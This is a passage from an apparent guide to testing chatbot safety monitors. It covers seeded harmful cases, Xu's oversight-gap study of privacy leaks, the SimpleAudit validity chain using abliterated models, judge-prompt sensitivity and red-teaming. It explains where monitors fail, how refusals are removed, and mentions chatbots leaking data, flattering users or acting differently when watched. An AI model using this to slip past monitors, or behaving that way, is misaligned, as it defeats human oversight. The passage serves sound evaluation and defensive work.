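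This produces a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the harmful part. A language model can write such pairs from reference material. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) gave a model a document, a question and the correct answer, and had it write a wrong answer that borrowed a misleading detail from the document. In their example, the document describes an American folk singer who is well known in Britain, and the wrong answer calls her British instead of American.

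Pairs are harder to pass by luck than separate cases. Suppose the invented authority makes 300 pairs, and its monitor gives these verdicts:

| Invented example | Harmless twin passed | Harmless twin flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful version flagged | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Harmful version missed | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

The monitor catches 90% of the harmful versions and gets both verdicts right in 83% of the pairs. A monitor that flags everything would catch all the harmful versions but get no pair right. The false-alarm rate on the harmless twins is 8%, but this is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic, because the twins resemble harmful replies much more closely than most harmless replies do.

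The label is only as certain as the step that creates it. A program that multiplies a dose by four always does so, but a language model told to write a dangerous reply may write a safe one or refuse. The label can't be inferred from the question either, because a chatbot may answer a dangerous question safely. Padhi and colleagues therefore had people label about 2,000 of their synthetic prompt-response pairs. The next section covers models with their refusals removed, which testers sometimes use when they need longer harmful texts.

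Padhi and colleagues also generated harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. Their ten categories included words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. The health authority could write harmless replies that look dangerous, such as detailed warnings about overdoses.

These texts were training data for the Granite Guardian monitors, and Padhi and colleagues published the instructions used to generate them. If an operator reused those instructions to test one of the monitors, the test cases would closely resemble its training data, and the result would probably overstate how well it performs on unfamiliar cases.

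### Planted errors in software

Programmers have used seeded cases since the 1970s. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM suggested planting known errors in a program to estimate how many unknown ones it contained. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, describes the procedure. One member of a team plants S errors, and the others look for errors without knowing which ones are planted. If they find s planted errors and n original ones, and both types are equally easy to find, the original number of errors N is about

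N = S · n / s.

If the team finds 70 of 100 planted errors, about 30% of the original errors probably remain as well.

The same formula can estimate how many harmful replies a monitor misses. Suppose the health authority's staff review a month's flagged replies and confirm that 150 are harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of seeded cases, the formula gives 150 / 0.9, or about 167 harmful replies, of which the monitor missed about 17. But if the monitor catches only 75% of real harmful replies, there were 200 and it missed 50.

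Equal difficulty is a strong assumption. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces the method to estimates of animal populations, in which biologists mark some animals and count how many of them appear in a later catch. The report warns that some errors are found quickly no matter who looks, while others are consistently hard to find. Searchers then find mainly the easy errors, and the estimate covers only those.

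The estimate is also unstable when there are few planted errors. If a program contains 20 planted errors and a tester finds 25 errors in all, the estimated total is 125 if four of the 25 are planted, 100 if five are, and 83 if six are.

Good seeds are hard to make because, as Pfleeger explains, nobody knows what the typical errors are before finding them. Records from similar projects can help, but a team on a new kind of project has none, and projects that look similar can differ in unexpected ways. An operator dealing with a new language or a new type of harm has the same problem.

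*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes how researchers took 17 programs that did the same job and made 408 versions with one planted error each. Both the planted errors and the original ones varied widely in how hard they were to find. This suggests that planted errors can cover a realistic range of difficulty, but an accurate estimate also needs the right proportions of easy and hard errors.

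Automatic planting can get those proportions wrong. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers, tools that feed a program many generated inputs to make it fail. The planted bugs tended to lie on the program's main path, which the fuzzers' inputs reach most easily, and this skewed the results. A set of harmful replies could be similarly biased if the generating model always states the dangerous advice plainly in the first sentence.

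### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports test security officers by adding synthetic threats to live screening. X-ray machines project pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto images of passengers' bags and record whether the officer notices. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported on software that would give the US aviation regulator such records for judging airport security teams. Officers see few real bombs, so without projected ones there would be almost no detections or misses to count.

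In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether officers' results on projected images predict how well they find real objects. They compared results from 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

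Officers who found more projected threats also found more real ones. When an officer's detection rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on projected images. Buser and colleagues conclude that the projections are useful for comparing officers, but that someone who detects 90% of projected threats probably won't detect 90% of real ones. Seeded cases may likewise be better for choosing between two monitors than for estimating either one's miss rate.

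Unrealistic images are one possible reason for the difference. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. After correcting for oversampling missed images, they found that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible situation. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase, where a threat is more likely to overlap with other items. The researchers warn that officers could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

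Detection rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years. The officers may have become more skilled or may have remembered the pictures, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The rise also made the test less informative, because most officers were close to the maximum by the last six months. Distinguishing better officers from worse ones with a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 means no measurement error) took 93 images per officer in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average rate approaches 90%.

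### Seeding a monitor's traffic

The invented health authority could send its monitor ten seeded cases a day, each with a question and a reply, among the roughly 6,700 real replies. This tests the whole system, including anything that cuts off long texts or changes their formatting before they reach the monitor. It also works if a contract forbids staff from reading the traffic, because the authority wrote the seeded cases and needs only the verdicts on those.

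Seeds must never reach a user. The authority should send them to the monitor from a test account with no recipient, and record which texts are seeds in a separate list so that no tag gives them away. It must also exclude seeds from its statistics, because at a base rate of 0.1%, ten seeds a day would outnumber the real harmful replies, of which there are about seven. Software engineers face a similar danger. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a professional guide's warning that planting faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there".

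If people review the flags, the seeds also test the reviewers. Reviewers should know that some flags will be tests but not which ones. Seeds also make harmful cases more frequent, which may make reviewers more alert, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. This frequency can't affect a monitor that reads each reply separately.

### The estimate and what its interval leaves out

After a month the authority has 300 seeded cases. Suppose the monitor catches 270, or 90%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the 95% confidence interval as

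[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.9, n is 300 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 86.1% to 92.9%.

This is a range for recall on cases like the seeds, and it allows only for the luck of drawing these 300 rather than others. Suppose that 30% of the real harm is unlike any of the seeds, perhaps because it is polite, spread over several replies or in a dialect that the authors don't speak, and that the monitor catches 40% of it. Recall on all the real harm is then

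0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%,

which is far below the interval. Making more seeds of the same kind doesn't help. With 2,700 catches in 3,000 cases, the interval narrows to between 88.9% and 91.0% and is still wrong about the live traffic.

Without labels, the authority knows neither the share of real harm that is unlike the seeds nor how much of that harm the monitor catches. It can still guess the share and report the range of recall that would follow. If the share is 30%, recall must be between 63% (if the monitor catches none of that harm) and 93% (if it catches all of it), before allowing for sampling error. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting the narrow interval.

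The interval also assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 cases consist of ten rewrites of each of 30 original replies, and results for rewrites of the same reply have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 cases give about as much information as 81 independent ones. The interval widens to 81.6% to 94.8%.

An average can also hide poor recall on the type of harm that matters most. Suppose the seeds cover five types of harm, with 60 cases each. The monitor catches 233 of the 240 cases in the first four types, but only 37 of the 60 in the fifth, where a reply discourages someone from seeing a doctor. Overall recall is still 90% (270 of 300), but if the fifth type makes up half of real harm, recall on real harm is about 79%. The authority should report recall for each type separately and show how the overall figure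 changes under different assumptions about each type's share of real harm.

Having two teams write seeds from the same policy, without seeing each other's work, can reveal missing types of harm. If the monitor catches 92% of one team's cases and 71% of the other's, the result depends heavily on who writes them, and real harm may well differ from both sets. Similar catch rates are less informative, because both teams may have overlooked the same harm. Red-teamers, who search adaptively for failures, can find types that neither team thought of.

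### Harm that one reply cannot reveal

Some harm doesn't show in the text of a single reply, however well the tester writes the seeds. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, studies this problem with a chatbot that serves many customers. A customer asks which delivery address the company has on file, and the chatbot gives one. If the address belongs to another customer, the chatbot has leaked private data, but the reply looks the same as a correct one.

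Detecting the leak requires running the same request twice with different data for the other customers. If the stated address changes, it depended on data that should have had no influence. Computer scientists call a requirement like this a 2-safety hyperproperty, because a violation shows only when two runs are compared. Xu gives other examples, such as a model that behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. The health authority would have this problem if its chatbot gave people with foreign names less urgent advice about the same chest pain, even though each reply might be acceptable on its own.

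Xu uses a classical result to show the best any monitor can do with one run. Let P₀ be the distribution of outputs from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from violating runs. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Let A be the set of outputs that the monitor passes. It correctly passes a share P₀(A) of clean outputs and correctly flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of violating ones. Therefore

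balanced accuracy = ½ · [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ · [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ · TV.

The last step holds because TV is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take. A monitor that decides partly at random also obeys the bound, because its balanced accuracy is an average over deterministic monitors that obey it. The best possible monitor reaches the bound by passing each output that is more likely in a clean run than in a violating one and flagging the rest.

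For example, suppose there are only three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability in clean runs | Probability in violating runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | 20% |
| Y | 30% | 30% |
| Z | 20% | 50% |

The largest difference is 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.3 and no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 65%. A monitor that flags only Z passes 80% of clean outputs and catches 50% of violations, which averages 65%. If it flags Y as well, it passes 50% and catches 80%, and the average is again 65%. A more capable model can't improve on this, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

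### Nine monitors and a 20-line program

Xu calls the distance between a monitor's balanced accuracy and this bound its oversight gap. Measuring the gap requires a test set with a known TV. Xu builds one with an "exchangeable construction". Each of 40 types of personal data has a pool of four interchangeable values. A program draws two values from a pool at random and tosses a fair coin to decide which belongs to the customer. A clean run shows the customer's value, and a leak shows the other one. Each value is as likely to appear in a clean run as in a leak, so TV is exactly 0 and no monitor can do better than chance.

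To make some leaks visible, the program sometimes takes the leaked value from a different type of data. The chatbot may then say that the customer's delivery address is "O+", a blood group. If this happens with probability λ, TV is exactly λ, because the pools don't overlap.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026. With TV at 0, where no monitor can beat chance, they scored about 50%. With TV at 1, every leak was a value of the wrong type. A program of about 20 lines that checks whether the value is in the right pool scored 100%, while the nine monitors averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models didn't clearly do better, although a test of nine models could reveal only a strong relationship.

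The monitors improved greatly when Xu told them what to check. The original instruction asked them to act as a privacy monitor and decide whether the session was safe to release. Xu added a rule to block any reply whose value was the wrong kind for the requested data. For the seven models tested both ways, average balanced accuracy at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. At TV = 0, the control, it went from 50.3% to 49.2%. A clear improvement there would have meant that the test set leaked its labels.

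The comparison with the short program is a little unfair, because the program has a list of valid values, while the original instruction doesn't explain that a value of the wrong kind indicates a leak. A monitor could reasonably classify "O+" as a harmless mistake, so the 60.9% partly reflects how vague the instruction was. Xu acknowledges that other wordings might also change the results considerably. An operator whose monitor does badly on seeded cases should try naming the check in the instructions before looking for a better model.

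### Giving the monitor a second run

The monitor needs more information to detect a leak when one run contains no evidence of it. Xu tested this with TV at 0, with and without a rule that the monitor should block the reply if the stated value differed between the two runs.

| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (it imagines the second run) |
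| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

When monitors imagined the second run, the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Most mismatches occurred because the monitor repeated the value it had already seen. When Xu let monitors answer that they could not verify the reply, they did so in only 12.6% of cases, although it was always the right answer.

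Two runs can agree by coincidence. With four possible values, this happens in a quarter of leaks, so even a perfect comparison has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The monitors scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. More runs are necessary if the chatbot's behaviour differs only in frequency, for example if it recommends an ambulance to one group slightly less often than to another. The number of runs needed then grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference between the two rates.

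Deciding what to compare is also difficult, because a chatbot rarely words a reply the same way twice. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in details mentioned in passing. When they checked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks in passing details but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

Xu derives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose that a reply contains m details, that a leak is equally likely to affect any one of them, and that each detail varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s of the details has

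balanced accuracy = ½ · [1 + (s/m) · (1 − q)ˢ].

With ten details and q at 10%, the best choice of s gives only 67%. If q falls to 1%, comparing all ten details gives 95%. An operator therefore gains a lot by comparing meaning, such as the recommended dose, instead of exact wording.

Further experiments suggest that the impossibility is general but the remedy is less reliable. Xu repeated the test with sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. Monitors with one run were again at chance. With two runs and a rule, they averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. In a test with records of AI agents' work, two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points as the records grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five held steady or improved.

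Monitors scored about 51% with one run and 91% to 93% with two runs and the rule on outputs from a real security flaw in server software. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different figures for this test and describe different ways of producing the second run.

### The bias that two judges missed

Xu's first test set was faulty. Xu wrote one pair of values by hand for each of the 40 types of data instead of drawing values at random. Two leading language models then judged the pairs, and both approved all 40 as plausible and impossible to classify from a single run.

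A simple count proved them wrong. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher rank than the other, and in 25 of these it was the leaked one. If the roles had been random, each pair would have been like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000027,

where the four numbers in brackets are the ways of getting zero, one, two or three exceptions among 28 pairs. This is a sign test. It showed that a monitor could beat chance just by distrusting large or late values, without knowing anything about the customers.

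Three findings didn't survive the correction:

- One model had scored 50% under every procedure, and Xu had concluded that nothing could help it. On the corrected set it reached 79%.
- Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse. The difference reversed.
- Monitors that had the customer's true value but no comparison rule had scored 90%. Their score fell to 68.2%, because they had been relying partly on the size of the values.

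Xu also later withdrew a fourth claim, that the oversight gap did not depend on capability, after the experiment with the added rule.

The bias exists only in the set as a whole, so a person who read the pairs one at a time could easily have missed it, as the judges did. Xu concludes that even unanimous agreement between judges is no evidence that a test set is sound.

The health authority's dose pairs have the same fault by design, because the harmful version always contains the larger number. A monitor that flagged any number above 5,000 would do very well on them. The authority can correct this by adding harmless replies with large numbers, such as a permitted dose in micrograms, and harmful replies with small numbers, such as an adult dose recommended for a baby.

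### Checks for a synthetic set

The following checks take little time compared with writing the cases, and only the first needs people to read them:

1. **Read a random sample without the labels.** If a reader agrees with the intended label in all of 50 cases, the rule of three puts the share of wrong labels below about 6%.
2. **Count one-sided differences.** For each minimal pair, a program records which version is longer, has more digits, contains the larger number or comes later in the alphabet, and applies a sign test to each feature. With 20 features, about one will fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so the tester should require a much smaller value.
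3. **Train a trivial classifier.** It sees only features that have nothing to do with harm, such as length and punctuation, and has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones that it didn't train on. Both versions of a pair must be on the same side of the split. If the classifier's balanced accuracy is 80%, Xu's bound implies that these features alone give a TV of at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and a monitor could score well without recognising any harm.
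4. **Compare the monitor with a word list.** Harmful replies do contain some telltale words, so a word list should do better than chance. If it does as well as the monitor, the set can't show that the monitor understands anything more.
5. **Hide the harmful part.** The tester replaces it, and the matching part of the twin, with the same neutral phrase. The two versions should now be identical. If they aren't, the generating model changed something else as well.
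6. **Try to tell synthetic replies from real ones.** A classifier compares the harmless twins with random live replies, nearly all of which are harmless too. If it separates them easily, the monitor may also be treating the seeds differently from real traffic.
7. **Include cases that nobody can classify.** The tester assigns their labels by a fair coin, as in the exchangeable construction. A monitor that does clearly better than 50% on them must be reading the labels from somewhere.
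8. **Keep the cases fresh.** Nobody should use them to train the monitor or set its threshold. The tester should replace some regularly, starting with those that every monitor catches.

A set that fails the second or third check usually needs to be generated in a better way, because deleting the problem cases one by one can introduce a new bias. For example, if a model rewrote only the harmful versions, the tester can have it rewrite the harmless ones too, so that both show the same traces of its style.

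## Testing the whole scoring apparatus with a known contrast

A monitor is often one part of a larger apparatus for comparing chatbots. One language model plays the user and asks difficult questions, the chatbot answers, and the monitor grades the conversation. The invented health authority could use such an apparatus to choose between two chatbots before either has real users. A difference between their scores might come from the chatbots, but it might also come from the questions, the grading or chance, and seeded cases test only the grading.

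To establish instrumental validity, Gautam and colleagues test the whole apparatus in three steps, which they call a validity chain. They check whether the score separates a safe chatbot from an unsafe one, depends mainly on the chatbot under test, and is stable over reruns.

### From conversations to a score

Their open-source tool, SimpleAudit, can run entirely on an operator's own computers. It gives language models three roles. The target is the chatbot under test. The auditor plays the user, starting from a short description of a scenario and continuing for a fixed number of turns. The judge then reads the conversation and gives it a grade from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. For N scenarios with grades s₁ to s_N,

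score = 100 · (s₁ + … + s_N) / 4N,

so a higher score means a safer chatbot, unlike the risk scores in earlier sections.

The tool also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, because an average can hide severe failures. Across 36 scenarios, a chatbot that gets a 3 every time and one that gets a 4 in 27 scenarios and a 0 in nine both score 75, but the second has a critical rate of 25%.

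Gautam and colleagues treat the scenarios, rubric, instructions, auditor, judge, number of turns, sampling settings and number of reruns as a single instrument. Changing any of these creates a new instrument, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### A chatbot and its copy without refusals

The first test needs two chatbots that are known to differ in safety. Gautam and colleagues compare an ordinary model with an "abliterated" copy. Abliteration finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is linked to refusing, and removes it. The copy then answers requests that the original would refuse, while its other abilities should stay about the same. (Testers can also use such copies to write long harmful replies for seeded cases, although someone still has to check the labels.)

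The experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, with ten runs for each combination of models. The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each with and without refusals. The auditors and judges came from the same family, had up to 122 billion parameters, and were never smaller than the target.

They measured the separation by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random run of the safe model scores higher than a random run of its copy. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ten runs of each model make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means the safe model scored higher in 98 of them, counting any tie as half.

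With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three target sizes. It ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across all twelve combinations of the three target sizes, the two largest auditors and the two largest judges. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest value is wide, from 0.71 to 1.00.

Gautam and colleagues also applied the chain to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that gives 38 scores. Its score for "concerning" behaviour passed all three tests. Its score for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended strongly on the target, but its AUROC was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes. This score failed the first test because it reflected something about the models other than the safety difference.

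### How much of the score comes from the target

For the second test, Gautam and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts each score from the identities of the target, auditor and judge. They then calculated partial eta squared for each of the three:

η² = SS(factor) / [SS(factor) + SS(residual)].

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS(factor) is the variation that the factor explains, and SS(residual) is the variation that none of the three factors explains.

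| Factor | All targets | Safe targets only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The values in a column can add up to more than 1 because each compares one factor only with the residual. They are easier to compare when converted back to ratios. Across all targets, the target explains 1.07 times as much variation as the residual, the auditor 0.40 times and the judge 0.33 times. The target is the largest factor, but the auditor and judge together explain about two thirds as much.

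The target's share also depends on which models the tester includes. These targets differed almost ninefold in size, and half had lost their refusal behaviour. With two similar candidates, the choice of auditor could matter more than the choice of target.

High values for the auditor and judge don't necessarily distort a comparison. If a strict judge takes ten points off every chatbot's score, the differences between chatbots stay the same. But an auditor or judge that affects some chatbots more than others can distort the comparison. This linear model counts such effects as part of the residual, so a tester should repeat the comparison with another auditor and another judge to see whether the ranking depends on the apparatus.

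### What the reruns show

In the third test, Gautam and colleagues compared the average of k runs with the average of all ten. For safe targets, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They conclude that ten runs stabilise a score to within about one point.

This conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are among the ten. If m is the average of all ten runs and x is the score of the run left out, then

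average of the other nine − m = (m − x) / 9.

The gap with nine runs is therefore always one ninth of the gap with one run. Here it falls from 8.3 to 0.9, as it would if a random number generator produced the scores.

The 8.3-point figure is more informative. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points for a single run, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 11/√10 = 3.5 points. These figures are for individual scenarios, and an average over many scenarios varies less.

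### Choosing the judge and the auditor

A judge can rank chatbots correctly and still treat severe failures as minor. Gautam and colleagues therefore counted how often their local judges gave "low" or "pass" to a conversation that GPT-5 had put in one of the two most severe grades. The 4-billion-parameter judge did this in 44% of cases, and the two largest local judges in about 10%. When GPT-5 graded the same conversations again, it did this in 4%.

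GPT-5 is a stronger judge but can still be wrong, and the comparison counts any mistake it shares with a local judge as agreement, so these figures are not miss rates. In their Manifund funding proposal, *SimpleAudit*, two of the researchers plan to have people label 500 conversations. They consider it plausible that judges, especially cheap local ones, will agree poorly with those labels.

Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, an account by the institute behind the tool, calls the choice of auditor a "Goldilocks problem" and recommends one whose ability matches that of the candidates. A weak auditor gives up too early and finds few failures, while a very strong one can make every candidate fail. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the safe models' scores largely disappeared.

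AUROC is a poor guide to that choice. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, switching to the largest local auditor lowered the AUROC for the smallest target from 0.97 to 0.89. This happened because the stronger auditor exposed more failures in the safe model, which lowered its scores, while the copy's scores were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

A vendor could exploit this by testing its own product with a weak auditor. Naming the auditor in the results lets others repeat the test with a stronger one.

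### Borealis and Gemma 3

Gautam and colleagues then used the instrument for a decision that a Norwegian public agency might face. They compared Google's Gemma 3 with Borealis, which the National Library of Norway (2026) built by training Gemma 3 further. The test covered 36 Norwegian scenarios in four categories, with five turns per conversation and ten runs per model. The table gives Borealis's result minus Gemma's in percentage points. Borealis did better where the score difference is positive or the critical-rate difference is negative.

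| Parameters | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language scenarios | Critical rate, language scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis is ahead overall at every size, although the difference at 1 billion parameters is within the noise. At 27 billion, its lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 10.7 points, calculated from the published standard deviations. That interval accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of scenarios.

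In the language scenarios at 27 billion parameters, Borealis has the higher average score but also more critical failures, so which model is safer depends on the measure. Neither model did well in absolute terms. The larger Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100 over all scenarios and failed critically in 15.3% of them.

A later round of tests shows how much the results depend on the choice of scenarios. In Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026), which covers 21 models, Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher than Gemma 3 on health. But when simulated users confidently insisted on something false, the two largest Borealis models scored 3.5 to 5.1 points lower than Gemma 3. An agency that tested only the original 36 scenarios would have missed this weakness.

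Results also go out of date quickly, because each new version needs its own test. The National Library released a new Borealis family on 26 May 2026, after the first comparison, and Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reports another launch in August.

### What the scores can support

Gautam and colleagues attach a "claim contract" to the instrument. It lists the claims the scores can support, the conditions for each, and the stronger claims that do not follow.

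| Supported claim | What must stay the same | What does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chatbot scores higher than another | The whole instrument | The chatbot is safe in general |
| The difference is concentrated in some categories | Category definitions and the way of averaging | The test covers every relevant harm |
| The difference in critical rates crosses a set limit | The severity scale and the definition of a critical failure | The chatbot is legal or acceptable to deploy |
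| The result depends on the judge | The conversations, or at least the target and auditor | The judge's verdicts are the truth |

Another of their experiments shows why the scenarios belong in the contract. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model led the Gemma 3 model of the same size by 60 points on English scenarios but by only 6 on Norwegian ones. The two sets covered different situations, so language may not be the only reason the gaps differ. The judge was also a Qwen model and may have been biased towards Qwen models.

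The hypothetical health authority could report that chatbot A scored 6 points higher than chatbot B on its scenarios, naming the auditor and judge and giving the interval and both critical rates. Because it has no evidence that its scenarios or grades represent the live service, it could not conclude that A makes fewer harmful statements to residents.

### Small differences and other harms

Removing a model's refusals is an extreme change, so an instrument that detects it may still be unable to separate two realistic candidates. Suppose that two chatbots' average scores differ by d, and that single runs vary around each average with a standard deviation σ. For bell-shaped noise,

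AUROC = Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 5 points and abliteration lowers the score by 40, the AUROC is practically 1. For two candidates that differ by 3 points, it is only 0.66. Ten runs of each would give a 95% interval of about −1.4 to 7.4 points for the difference, so the health authority couldn't tell which was safer. It would need about 44 runs of each chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

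The contrast also covers only one kind of safety. Since the copy differs from the original mainly in not refusing, a program that counted phrases such as "I can't help with that" would probably pass all three tests, yet it would completely miss wrong doses and answers that discourage people from seeing a doctor. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast doesn't represent all unsafe behaviour, and they suggest trying the chain on deliberately useless instruments as a next step.

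A judge can also pass the chain despite a high miss rate. If it misses half of the harmful replies from every chatbot, it may still rank the chatbots correctly. Such a judge is good enough for choosing between chatbots, but not for blocking replies.

The health authority can add a smaller contrast that is closer to its own risks. For example, it could run the same chatbot with and without the instruction to send people with signs of a stroke to hospital. Someone would have to check a sample of conversations to confirm that removing the instruction makes the advice worse. If the advice is worse but the score barely changes, the instrument is insensitive to a harm the authority cares about, even if it detects missing refusals well.

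### Twelve wordings of the same judge

The contract requires a fixed judge, but the wording chosen for the judge's instructions can affect the result considerably. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in a reply separately or to give one overall assessment, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

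The judge scored the same replies with every prompt. Six models had written these replies to 400 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. For DeepSeek V3, the share of replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from wording alone, as the share varied by up to 20.1 percentage points among prompts with the same structure and the same description of the judge.

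The rankings of the six models were more stable. Zhang compared them with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, so two prompts typically disagreed about roughly one of the 15 pairs of models. Most disagreements were about models with similar results. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, a lower one under two and the same rate under one.

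This partly supports Gautam and colleagues' decision to rely on comparisons instead of absolute scores. DeepSeek V3 did worse than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, but the gap ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 percentage points. The prompts changed DeepSeek's rate far more than GPT-4.1's, so subtracting one rate from the other didn't cancel out the judge's strictness. An operator who requires a 15-point lead before paying for a more expensive chatbot could decide either way depending on the prompt.

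Copyright requests caused much of the instability. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the wording of the prompt may determine the judge's verdict in many of these cases. The rate for harassment didn't vary, but only because the judge never called a harassment reply harmful, so this result is little evidence of how the judge would rate real harassment under the different prompts.

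The experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is the most accurate. Zhang also describes no independent check that the prompts were equivalent, whereas Weng and colleagues describe one in their study of reworded policies. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since the main results give a range of 18.6 points for GLM-5 and an appendix gives 6.4 for what should be the same calculation.

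The health authority can run this check without new conversations by storing the ones it has and grading them again. It could write five versions of the judge's instructions, confirm with a colleague that they mean the same thing, and report the lowest and highest difference between its two chatbots. If the sign of the difference changes between versions, the authority can't tell from these scores which chatbot is safer.

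## Red-teaming the monitor

Severity ladders, seeded cases and known contrasts can reveal only failures that somebody thought to test for. A red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that searches for inputs on which the monitor fails. It can find unexpected failures because it sees how the monitor responds and adjusts its next attempt. A confirmed miss proves that the monitor has a weakness, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the monitor is reliable, because the team may have had too little time, skill or access.

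### Deciding what counts as a failure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for companies that build leading AI models to check whether their safeguards against misuse work. A company states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Red-teaming is one kind of evidence in the third step, along with tests on existing datasets and automated tests of robustness. The institute also advises having outsiders gather or assess the evidence.

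A red team needs the first step because it can't recognise a successful attack without a requirement. The institute suggests rewriting each policy statement as an outcome the safeguards must prevent, and naming the people they must stop. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) similarly argues for testing a product against its own safety specification and realistic threats rather than abstract ethical principles.

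The invented health authority could require its monitor to flag every reply that recommends more of a medicine than the leaflet allows, whether the user is a confused resident or someone trying to get such advice on purpose. The authority should report results for the two groups separately, because a miss that a worried parent can cause with a first message is more urgent than one that takes an expert a week to find.

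A red-teamer's attempt succeeds if the reply breaks a named rule and the monitor doesn't flag it at the live threshold. The authority should write this definition down before the search begins, or it may be tempted to dismiss awkward findings as unrealistic.

### People, access and pay

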